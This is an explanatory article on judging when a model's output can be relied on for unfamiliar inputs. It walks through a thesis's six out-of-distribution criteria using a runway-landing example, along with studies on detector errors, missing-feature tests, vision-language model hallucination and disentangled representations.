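# Judging whether a model can be relied on for unfamiliar inputs without labelled outliers

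## What the six criteria are and what they judge

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. A model in use receives inputs that its training data didn't include, such as scans from a different make of hospital machine, a road under snow, or a runway at dusk. It returns an output for all of them, so somebody has to decide for each input whether the output is usable. They usually have to set up that decision in advance, without examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

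The six criteria come from a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022). Valentin asked what a regulator could check before allowing a neural network to help land an aircraft or treat a patient, and listed what should be true of every input the system accepts. The criteria address the problem that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

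### How a model comes to be confidently wrong

Training teaches a classifier the features that separate its classes, and little else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that then receives a picture of an airplane. Its two output probabilities must still add up to one. If the airplane shares a feature that distinguished cats from dogs in training, the network can assign nearly all of the probability to one animal, although the picture looks like neither.

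*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, as almost any input is scaled up, a ReLU network gives one class a probability that tends to 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each class score changes linearly with α at its own rate. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in that region. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others therefore widens without limit, which drives the probability of that class towards 1. The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but nothing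 in the architecture makes confidence fall as inputs move away from the training data.

Models that predict a number can express their uncertainty as an interval, but these intervals fail too. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten methods whose intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals were about right when the test images resembled the training images, but under distribution shift every method became highly overconfident on many of the datasets. In one task, the model estimates a chair's yaw (its horizontal turning angle) from a picture. One version of this task trains the model only on angles between 15 and 75 degrees and tests it on angles from 0 to 90.

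Valentin treats a model's stated uncertainty as another of its outputs. On an unfamiliar input, it can be wrong for the same reasons as the prediction, so a separate check has to establish whether the uncertainty estimate still holds for that input.

### Detectors and their two errors

A detector is that separate check. It usually computes a score for each input, then accepts or flags the input depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is its highest class probability. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) show that this score can miss unusual inputs. One image classifier they studied describes each image with 768 numbers just before its decision, and for small changes to those numbers, the confidence responds to movement in only one direction of the 768-dimensional space. An image can therefore be unusual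 in any of the other 767 directions while the confidence barely changes. For this reason, other detectors score how far an input's internal description lies from those of the training inputs.

A detector can make two kinds of error, whatever score it uses. It raises a false alarm when it flags an input the model would have handled, and it makes a missed detection when it accepts an input the model could not handle. Raising the threshold for flagging an input can reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. For example, if three normal inputs have unusualness scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two outliers have scores of 3 and 5, a threshold of 2.5 catches both outliers but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 4.5 raises no false alarms but misses one outlier.

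Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random outlier gets a higher unusualness score than a random normal input. In the example, the outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs of an outlier and a normal input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested how well a standard distance-based score detected dogs as outliers. The AUROC was only 0.537 because training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped.

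The other common figure is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Its name, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is confusing because sources differ on which inputs count as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal inputs as positives, so its false positives are missed detections, whereas a false positive in Valentin's thesis is a false alarm. The terms "false alarm" and "missed detection" avoid the confusion. The 95% setting is a benchmark convention and would be a poor choice for a cockpit. A camera that delivers one image a second over a three-minute approach would set off nine false alarms on average, even if every image were normal.

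All these figures depend on first sorting the test inputs into normal ones and outliers, and researchers disagree about how to do it. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector that combines several classifiers, follows the majority view. On this view, a semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, so no known answer is correct and the detector should flag the input. A covariate shift changes the look of known classes, through lighting, style or image quality, and the detector should accept the input because the classifier ought to handle it. The standard example of covariate shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

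However, a model may fail to cope. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, although the correct labels did not change. Any choice of the step at which the images left the distribution is arbitrary. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) makes the same point more generally, since covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task unanswerable. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a broader definition that covers any test sample to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". That definition depends on the model rather than the data. Valentin makes a similar argument with the example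 of a runway.

### The runway and the eagle

A model has to estimate an aircraft's sideways offset and yaw from one image, taken by a single onboard camera that looks down the runway. It has to work for offsets of up to 10 metres and yaws of up to 15 degrees either way, under irregular light, on different runways and with unforeseen objects in view. Outside those ranges its estimates need not be right, but the system must flag the image.

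Valentin assumes that a set of semantic features, properties of the scene that mean something to people, generates each image. Sideways offset and yaw are the content, the features that the model must predict. Everything else, including time of day, choice of runway and features nobody has thought of, is style, which the model should ignore. This split reflects how the image is formed. Turning the aircraft rotates the runway's sidelines in the image by an amount that depends on the sideways offset but not on the time of day. A lower sun changes the reflections and shadows, differently on different tarmac, but not the angle of the sidelines.

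Suppose an eagle appears in the top left corner of an otherwise ordinary image. No training image had an eagle, so the picture could never have come from the training distribution, and by the literal definition it is an outlier. Yet the sidelines are all there, and the model should give a good answer. Valentin argues that nobody knows how to define "close enough" to the training images for raw pixels without a great deal of human bias or a very large dataset. Guérin and colleagues give a geometric reason to doubt that nearness to the data will settle the question. In spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, new points almost never lie between old ones, so even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images span. Under a strict reading, only the training images themselves are indisputably inliers.

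The alternative is to describe the intended distribution in words, as all feasible images of an approach to a runway with a clear sky, an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, and the sun at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn. Valentin objects that someone can always add another property, so it is never clear when the description is complete. Valentin also argues that even a precise description would guarantee little about the model, because any finite training set covers only part of the described images and the model may err on the rest. For these reasons Valentin calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer.

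It is still useful to distinguish between forms of novelty. An image may combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way, such as a yaw of 14 degrees at dusk when every dusk image in training showed a nearly straight aircraft. It may contain a new style feature, like the eagle. Or it may have nothing in common with the training data. Flagging the image is obviously right only in this last case.

### A definition by reliance

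In place of a comparison with the training data, Valentin's definition goes by whether the model's output is fit to use. An input is in-distribution, in this sense, if three things hold for the models that a given training setup produces:

- a true label exists;
- the models' stated uncertainty is very likely to be well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, or to achieve good coverage, meaning that the stated interval contains the true value as often as it should;
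- the models' predictions are close to one another.

Every other input is out-of-distribution. The eagle image passes if the bird doesn't affect the models' estimates. A photograph of a cat fails because it has no sideways offset to estimate. A hazy runway can pass even when the estimate is poor. For example, if a model estimates an offset of 2 metres to the left, give or take 3, and the true offset is 4.5 metres to the left, the interval contains the true value. A flight controller that takes the interval into account can still use the estimate.

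The "models" in the definition are those that retraining would produce with a different random seed, a resampled dataset, another architecture or slightly different settings. Valentin wants the status of an input to depend on the whole setup, because a single network might get a strange image right by luck. If the predictions of other models trained in the same way on the same task scatter over ten metres, the one good answer is no reason for trust. Because an image's status depends on the setup, it can also change. A night image that was out-of-distribution may become in-distribution once the training set includes night approaches.

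Under the rival definition by Guérin and colleagues, an input is out-of-model-scope when the particular network in use gets it wrong. This is simple to measure on labelled data and closer to what an operator of that network wants to know. For regression it needs a tolerance, since no estimate in metres is ever exactly right, and lucky correct answers count as in scope. Valentin's thesis puts no numbers on "close" or "very likely" in its definition, and it doesn't fix the set of retrained models. The same image can pass the mild test of retraining with new seeds alone and fail the severe test of using new architectures. Calibration is also a property of many predictions, so for one image with one true value, the condition makes sense only as a statement about how many of the retrained models would give an interval that contains that value.

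### The six criteria

Nobody can check the definition directly while the system is running, because the true value is what the model is there to estimate. Valentin therefore breaks it down into six criteria. When a detector accepts an input, the first five should hold:

1. The input contains all the semantic features that the prediction needs, and a true value exists.
2. The model recovers a compact description of those features.
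3. The model combines the features correctly into a prediction, even when the combination is new.
4. The prediction stays stable from one retrained model to the next.
5. The stated uncertainty is calibrated, or has the right coverage.
6. Whoever builds the detector does so without outlier labels, that is, without examples marked as out-of-distribution.

Criterion 1 concerns the input alone. If fog hides the sidelines, no model can recover the offset. Criteria 2 to 4 concern the model. It first turns the image into a representation, a list of numbers that should capture the relevant features, and then computes the prediction from that list. Either step can fail on its own. Criterion 4 adds a comparison across an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. Criterion 5 concerns the output, and Valentin calls it in some sense the actual goal. Valentin derives it from the others.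 If the uncertainty is right on the training and test data, and the new input has similar features that the model encodes correctly, then it is "natural to assume" that the uncertainty is right here too. Valentin offers this as a plausibility argument, without proof. Criterion 6 concerns how the detector was built. It is meant to keep the builder from fitting the detector to the outliers at hand, since later ones may look different.

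Acceptance should imply criteria 1 to 5, so an input that fails any of them must be flagged, but a flag does not imply that anything has failed. For criterion 1, Valentin considers adding the converse, that every flagged input really lacks some necessary information, and concludes that it is not strictly required. This makes sense for a safety system, since a missed detection can put a wrong position into the flight controls, while a false alarm loses the use of one image. However, a detector that flags everything meets the first five criteria, because it never accepts a bad input, and is still useless. Guérin and colleagues describe the harm from false alarms as lost availability, the readiness of a system to do its job. Valentin addresses this problem outside the criteria by having the builder set acceptable rates for both errors beforehand. People then inspect the flagged training and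 validation images by hand to find what caused each flag.

### The assumptions underneath

Valentin's proposed tests for the criteria rely on five assumptions about the task. The thesis covers only problems where all five hold, though most can be partly relaxed.

The first assumption is that a small set of content and style features generates each input through some unknown random process, as in the runway example. The second is that the content features are numbers and are statistically independent of one another, so knowing the yaw gives no information about the sideways offset. Valentin uses "disentangled" for features that are independent and meaningful to people. The word also describes a representation in which each number tracks one such feature and no other. The third assumption is that the content features are also independent of the style features, so the hour and the choice of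 runway give no information about the aircraft's position. This may not hold at real airports. Where a steady crosswind makes pilots point the nose off the runway line, the choice of runway does carry information about the yaw, and a model could learn to exploit it.

The fourth assumption is that the operating range of the content features is known and that the training data cover all of it evenly. For the runway, this means offsets spread uniformly up to 10 metres either side of the centreline and yaws up to 15 degrees either way. Within that range, only style can be unfamiliar. The assumption adds to the three-part definition because an aircraft 12 metres off the centreline must be flagged, although a true value exists and retrained models might agree on it. This matters for the model that Valentin goes on to propose, because its last step rescales every estimate to the permitted range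 and would place that aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline.

Finally, each input should have one clear answer, up to some margin of error. Valentin's counterexample is an image of two adjacent runways, where the offset could refer to either. For a later system, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) used runway images of which about 64% came from airports with parallel runways. They had to paint a coloured mark into the images of these airports to show which runway they meant.

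The thesis contains no experiment on the criteria. Valentin supplies code for several of the tests and describes a model designed to satisfy all the criteria. The model has several encoders that turn an image into a representation, and a final step that needs no numerical labels. Valentin acknowledges in the conclusion that there is no empirical evidence for the model yet, either from its prediction errors or from the thesis's own tests. The only computational study in the thesis is a simulation of how many samples a calibration test needs.

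## Criterion 1: does the input contain what the prediction needs?

The cat picture fails Criterion 1 because it has no true offset, and the fogged runway image fails because no model can recover its true offset.

The features a prediction needs vary from input to input and depend on what other information the system has. For example, a camera might point straight along a runway 30 metres wide, from a height of 10 metres, with the aircraft 5 metres right of the centreline. The left sideline is then 20 metres to the side and the right one 10 metres. In the image, both lines run down from the point in the distance where they meet. For each pixel a line drops, it moves sideways by its distance to the side divided by the camera's height, which is 2 pixels for the left line and 1 for the right. With both lines visible, the height cancels out, and the offset is 15 × (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 5 metres, where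 15 is half the runway's width. With the left line hidden, the right line looks the same from 10 metres up and 5 metres right of centre as it does from 12 metres up and 3 metres right of centre. The image then lacks something the prediction needs, unless another instrument supplies the height.

### The hiding test

Valentin's check uses the trained model and its ordinary training and validation images. Someone copies some of these images, obscures one semantic feature in each copy, and labels the copy with the hidden feature. (A dataset that already marks features as present or absent can replace the copies.) They run the images through the model and train an "existence detector" on the representations. This small classifier predicts from an image's representation whether the image contains each feature. They then measure how often it detects the missing feature in copies it did not train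 on. Finally, they run it on ordinary images, and a person checks every flagged image to see whether a feature is missing.

The counts below are invented, to show what such a test could turn up.

| Images not used for training the detector | Number | Flagged as lacking a sideline |
|---|---|---|
| Left sideline hidden under a grey patch | 200 | 188 |
| Right sideline hidden under a grey patch | 200 | 122 |
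| Grey patch over grass, both sidelines visible | 200 | 58 |
| Ordinary images | 2,000 | 40 |

The detector finds 94% of the hidden left sidelines but only 61% of the right ones. The pooled figure of 77.5% would hide this difference, so each feature needs its own count. The third row is a control that Valentin's description does not include. The detector flags 29% of the images with a harmless patch, compared with 2% of ordinary images. It has therefore partly learned to recognise grey patches, and may miss real fog.

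Suppose someone inspects the 40 flagged ordinary images and finds spray or fog over a sideline in 22, a runway partly outside the frame in 5, and nothing wrong in 13. Those 13 are false alarms, and the other 27 are bad images that nobody had noticed in the dataset. Because the inspection covers only flagged images, it can't reveal the more dangerous error, which is accepting an ordinary image that lacks a sideline.

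How the tester hides a feature can matter as much as which feature is hidden. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave seven open vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, the option to answer "unknown". Two of the models chose it on 78% and 81% of questions when noise degraded the image, but on less than 10% when the image was blacked out and never when there was no image. A detector that passes a test with one kind of damage may therefore fail with another.

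The doctored copies also conflict somewhat with Criterion 6, which forbids building a detector with outlier labels, because they carry such labels. They can be used to measure a detector, since Valentin allows labelled outliers for evaluation. But if the existence detector trains on them and then decides which inputs to accept, its builder has used outlier labels. Although the copies come from normal data alone, training on them still risks fitting the detector to the outliers at hand, which Criterion 6 is meant to prevent.

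### What a trained model can register

The criterion concerns the input, but Valentin concedes that it can usually be checked only through the model. The existence detector works only if the model's representation changes when a feature disappears. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* which changes a trained classifier can detect.

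In their simplest case, the inputs of each class form a round cloud of points with the same spread, and the cloud of class i has its centre at μᵢ. The semantic difference space is the set of directions along which the centres differ:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

The directions perpendicular to S make up the "covariate space". If cats are centred at (−2, 0) and dogs at (2, 0), S is the horizontal axis and the covariate space is the vertical axis. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about training, a linear classifier ends up with no weight on the covariate space. Foxes centred at (2, 50) would therefore produce the same outputs as dogs, although they lie far from every training example.

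The same thing happened with real photographs. Long and colleagues merged 100 dog breeds into a single class, trained a network on that class and 99 others, and applied 15 detection methods to 26 new breeds. The AUROC for telling new breeds from familiar ones was between 0.50 and 0.53. When they trained a network with the 100 breeds as separate classes, 13 of the 15 methods scored above 0.70. Both networks saw the same familiar breeds, but only the second had labels that gave it a reason to tell them apart. (The first is a case of feature collapse, the mapping of a new kind of input onto a familiar representation, which Criterion 2 covers.)

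For nonlinear networks, they prove a weaker result, an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. The limit shrinks as the training loss falls, and it grows as the range over which the feature varied in training narrows. So a runway model trained on images from all hours should learn to ignore the time of day. But if every training image showed both sidelines, their presence never varied, and the theorem sets no limit on how the model responds when one is missing. The representation might hardly change, or it might change to something unusual. This is a reason to run the hiding test rather than try to predict its result.

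Long and colleagues did not test this application to missing features. Their experiments cover only image classification, and their theorem for nonlinear networks assumes independent inputs and a response that is constant within the region analysed. One of their results does favour the existence detector. On SSB-hard, a difficult benchmark, the best of ten detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.772, while a simple linear classifier trained on labelled outliers reached 0.968 from the same network's representation. The representation therefore contained useful information that the ten methods didn't use.

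### Does a missing feature fall back to a default?

Valentin conjectures that a well-structured model would make gaps in the input easy to find. If each semantic feature has its own place in the representation, a hidden feature might leave its place at the default value used before the model receives any evidence, so a detector would only have to look for defaults.

Another part of the thesis points to a difficulty with this, which is that zero may be a regular value. Offsets run from −10 to 10 metres, so a default of 0 means "on the centreline", and an aircraft that the model cannot locate would appear to be perfectly placed. "Missing" needs a code of its own. An encoder that outputs a spread with each value could supply one, because 0 ± 0.2 metres and 0 ± 6 metres are different outputs. (The standard deviation of offsets spread evenly over the permitted range is about 6 metres.)

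The thesis has no experiment on this. Vision-language models lack the structure that the conjecture assumes, but they do show how large trained networks behave when a feature disappears: they often give a confident, ordinary answer. The closest thing to a hiding test on such models is *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers erased one expected part, such as an airplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs, mostly with an image-editing model, and had a human check every result. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models were right 93% to 98% of the time on the original photographs. On the edited ones, they correctly answered "not visible" between 44.1% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview).

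When Guo and colleagues gave the models the output of a simulated perfect object detector, which never found the part, the best score rose only to 82.2%. In one case, a model cropped the picture to look for an airplane's horizontal stabiliser and, when the crop plainly lacked one, attributed the absence to the cropping. The photographs are few and hand-picked, so the percentages show that capable models can fail this way, but not how often they do in everyday use.

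Models can also fail this way when the whole image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on visual questions in 20 categories without attaching any image. Every model, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked 200 times to diagnose a medical image that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often named a disease, including urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma. A detector that looks for one fixed default answer would miss these responses.

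An operator also can't rely on asking the model. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld either the image or the text from ten vision-language models, asked whether having the missing input would change the answer, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 settings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The typical rate of actual change reached 70.1% on one task, while the typical predicted rate never exceeded 9.6%.

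Newer models also have this problem with text. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) includes 162 medical questions for which the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. The prompt did not warn that some questions had no answer. Such warnings had raised the older GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to roughly half. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI says this related model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, but this is a developer's description of its own product and concerns ambiguous instructions more than impossible questions.

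### Finding the gap in the representation

A language model that answers a question without the information it needs may still represent internally that the information is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran questions through six open models and trained a linear classifier on the representation at the last word of the prompt to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Their six datasets cover maths problems that lack a quantity, passages that lack the answer, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. One of the passage datasets contains each question twice, the second time with a similar but useless paragraph in place of one that the answer depends on.

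When tested on the dataset it was trained on, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. When it was trained on one maths dataset and tested on the other, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97, and for the two passage datasets it was 0.77 to 0.90. So the trace carries over to new data when the kind of gap stays the same. When the kind of gap changed, the results varied widely with the model and the layer used, and some were below chance.

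They also ran a control similar to the patch over grass, using a classifier that saw only the words of the question and involved no language model. It scored 0.94 on both datasets of questions that nobody can answer, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and were worded differently, so high scores on those datasets prove little. On the two datasets with closely matched pairs, the same classifier did no better than chance, which makes the results on those pairs much more convincing.

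The method performed poorly in conversations where the user reveals the task one piece at a time. At the layers where they worked best on single questions, the classifiers scored only 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models tested, and in 74% to 98% of conversations they classified the information as complete too early, by one to two turns on average. Classifiers trained on conversations did far better, but so did a classifier that used only the words. Kamiński and colleagues then used the classifier to decide when a model should decline a single question. Models behaved correctly 15 to 21 percentage points more often than with no intervention, but 5 to 9 points less often than with a one-line instruction to abstain.

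*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) looks for signs that a model given an image is not using it. It labels an answer as suspect when the model gives nearly the same one without the image. In two open models, linear classifiers that read one layer-by-layer stream of activations identified the suspect answers on matched pairs of questions with 57% to 75% accuracy. Classifiers that used the difference between two matched examples reached up to 97%, but an operator judging a single incoming image has no matched example to compare it with.

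### When nobody has listed the necessary features

The hiding test covers only the features that someone thought to hide. The list of features is short for a runway, but nobody can write one in advance for open questions put to a language model, because each question needs different facts.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that doesn't need a list, for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model along with the question. The context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system can use it while running,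 but a context that contains a wrong answer can also count as sufficient.

A different model can do the rating, which avoids checking the input through the model under judgment. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs of question and context. The rater must be able to understand the input, and such a rater is easier to find for English text than for runway images. It can also share the blind spots of the model it checks.

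The 2024 models in the study handled insufficient context badly, and retrieval seemed to make them less likely to decline a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Yet the models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the model had learned the missing fact in training. For models with that much stored knowledge, Criterion 1 depends on the model as well as the input.

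Flagging every insufficient input would therefore discard many good answers. Joren and colleagues combined the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, and set a threshold on the combined score. In the best case, the open model Gemma 27B on one set of questions, this raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with the model's estimate alone, at the same share of questions answered. On another set, where the same model was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the verdict did not improve accuracy.

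## Criterion 2: does the model recover the features it needs?

A model can fail even when the input contains all the information the prediction needs, because it may represent the input incorrectly. Criterion 2 covers this step from the image to the representation. Valentin describes two ways the step can fail.

The encoder may get a feature wrong. It may encode a visible sideline as missing, encode a hidden one as present, or place the aircraft at the wrong offset. Feature collapse, illustrated by the merged dog breeds under Criterion 1, is another error of this kind. Alternatively, the structure built into the model may not suit the input. The representation may have too few numbers to hold everything that matters, or it may be designed for independent features when the real ones vary together, as yaw and choice of runway do under a steady crosswind.

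For wrongly encoded features, Valentin reuses the existence detector from Criterion 1 and also checks the prediction error on validation images. For unsuitable structure, the main advice is to understand the task well. One can also check this in practice by enlarging the representation step by step, retraining, and seeing whether the error keeps falling.

A low validation error only shows that the encoder handles images like those in the dataset. To judge reliability on other images, the thesis relies on disentanglement. Valentin argues that if the content numbers carry no information about style, the model is very unlikely to base its predictions on accidental correlations, such as a link between the hour and the yaw in the training flights.

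### Testing for disentanglement

Valentin uses three terms to describe how well a representation separates the features of a scene:

- **Modularity:** each number in the representation tracks only one feature.
- **Compactness:** each feature takes up only one number, or a few.
- **Explicitness:** the relation between number and feature is linear, so multiplying the number by a constant and adding another constant gives the feature.

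Modularity fails if one number mixes offset and yaw, compactness fails if the offset is spread over five numbers, and explicitness fails if a number equals the cube of the offset. The goal in the thesis is the strictest case, with exactly one number for each content feature and a linear relation between them.

The test needs images with known features. For each content feature v, the tester fits a linear regression on all the numbers z₁, …, zₘ in the representation:

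v = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ

Dividing each estimated coefficient by its standard error gives a t-statistic. If a number adds nothing to the linear prediction, its t-statistic falls outside the range from about −2 to 2 in only 5% of cases, so a coefficient with a t-statistic outside that range counts as significant. The representation passes only if each content feature has exactly one significant coefficient and no two features have theirs on the same number. The tester then regresses each labelled style feature on the content numbers, and the representation fails if any of these coefficients is significant.

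The t-statistics below are invented, for a representation with two content numbers.

| Feature | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset (content) | 310 | 0.7 |
| Yaw (content) | −1.1 | 254 |
| Hour of day (style) | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Offset and yaw each have their own number, but z₂ also carries some information about the hour, so the representation fails.

A linear test can miss a nonlinear leak. Suppose z₁ equals the offset in metres plus 0.1 × h², where h is the number of hours before or after noon. At six in the morning and six in the evening, the encoder places the aircraft 3.6 metres too far to one side. But if the images are spread evenly around noon, mornings and evenings cancel out, so regressing the hour on z₁ gives a slope of zero and the representation passes the test. A more flexible regression, or a plot of z₁ against the hour, would reveal the leak.

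The test also allows a somewhat curved relation between the content numbers and the true offsets. In the model that Valentin proposes, training pushes each content number towards a bell-curve distribution, while the true offsets are spread evenly over their range. Even a perfect encoder would therefore produce a curved relation, but a straight line would still explain about 95% of the variance, so the encoder would pass the t-test.

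The verdict also depends on how many images the tester has. For a weak correlation r and n images, the t-statistic is roughly r × √n. A correlation of 0.01, which explains one ten-thousandth of the variance, gives a t of 0.3 with 1,000 images and 10 with a million, so the same harmless leak passes on a small dataset and fails on a large one. A correlation of 0.1 explains a hundred times as much variance, but with 100 images it gives a t of only 1 and passes. Running many tests also adds false alarms. With two content numbers and ten style features, the tester runs 20 style tests, and if they are independent, a flawless representation has a 64% chance of failing at least one. It would be better to limit the share of variance that a content number may explain in a style feature, and to use the t-test only to check that the dataset is large enough to measure that share.

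A model that passes all these tests has been checked only against the style features that somebody has labelled. An unlabelled feature, such as an eagle, could shift the offset number even if the hour and the runway do not.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, a model cannot find the separate features even from a large collection of unlabelled images.

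The simplest case has two independent features that follow bell curves, say offset and yaw, each measured in standard deviations. Define two new quantities:

a = (offset + yaw)/√2 and b = (offset − yaw)/√2

These also follow independent bell curves. Together, a and b determine the offset and the yaw, and so the image. Both descriptions therefore generate the same collection of images, and an algorithm that receives only images has no evidence for preferring either. But in the second description, changing only the offset changes both a and b.

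The theorem extends this to any two or more independent features that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new quantity depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. For features spread evenly over a range, as in the runway task, one way is to stretch them into bell curves, mix them as above, and squeeze the results back into an even spread.

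The proof covers arbitrary data, so a method might still succeed if its built-in biases suited the real features. Locatello and colleagues checked for this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the strength of the training penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled representations reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

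They also compared six measures of disentanglement. Most agreed at least mildly, but the measure of modularity did not correlate with the others. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled. A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

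### Learning from pairs

Pairs of images that share a feature provide the missing evidence. For example, two images might have the same offset, 1, but yaws of 0 and 1. Only one number changes in the true description, but both change in the mixed description, where a goes from 0.71 to 1.41 and b from 0.71 to 0. A learner that knows the images share one feature can therefore reject the mixed description.

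Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that a learner can recover each feature separately, in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale, if it knows how many features differ within each pair of images, even without knowing which. The proof assumes unlimited data, a smooth and reversible process that turns features into images, and pairs varied enough to single out every feature. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had earlier analysed what several kinds of weak labelling can and cannot guarantee, including pairs whose shared feature is known.

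Valentin uses pairs of images with a known shared feature, which makes training simpler but requires more information. The method starts with images annotated with their content features and matches those that agree in one feature and differ in all the others. The training loss never uses an offset in metres, but building the pairs still requires knowing which images have the same offset.

The model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a list of bell curves, each with a mean μ and a spread σ, and its decoder tries to redraw the image from numbers sampled from those curves. The ordinary loss penalises poor redrawings and curves that stray far from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The paired version adds one step between encoder and decoder. If images x and x′ share feature i, both receive the same averaged curve for that feature:

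μ̂ᵢ = (μᵢ + μ′ᵢ)/2 and σ̂ᵢ = (σᵢ + σ′ᵢ)/2

The other curves stay unchanged. For example, two runway images might share an offset but differ in yaw. The encoder gives the offset number as 0.8 ± 0.2 for one image and 0.4 ± 0.4 for the other, so the decoder receives 0.6 ± 0.3 for both. It receives the yaw numbers, −1.1 and 0.9, as the encoder gave them.

If the encoder stored any of the yaw in the offset number, averaging that number across the pair would erase part of the difference between the images, and the decoder would draw both runways at the wrong angle. Training therefore moves everything that differs within the pair into the other numbers. The averaged number is useful to the decoder only if it holds something the images share. Pairs that share a yaw train the yaw number in the same way.

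This works only if the images in a pair differ in everything else. If two images with the same offset always came from the same flight, they would also share the runway and the hour, and the averaging could mix those into the offset number. Locatello and colleagues tested a related error in their 2020 study. They told a pair-based method about one feature that differed within each pair, although others could differ too. The method then averaged numbers that should have stayed separate, and its results got worse, especially on datasets with many features.

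Their own method doesn't need this information. For each pair, it measures the distance between the two curves for every number, then averages the curves whose distance is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest distances. They compared models trained on pairs with 9,000 models trained on single images, using five datasets that included photographs of a robot arm. The models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled, and the training loss was enough to identify good ones without labels. They also trained a classifier on examples in which one irrelevant feature never varied, for instance using only red objects, and tested it on objects of every other colour. More disentangled representations tended to give higher accuracy. This is evidence for the property that Criterion 2 needs, but it comes from datasets in which the researchers knew every feature and controlled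 nearly all of them.

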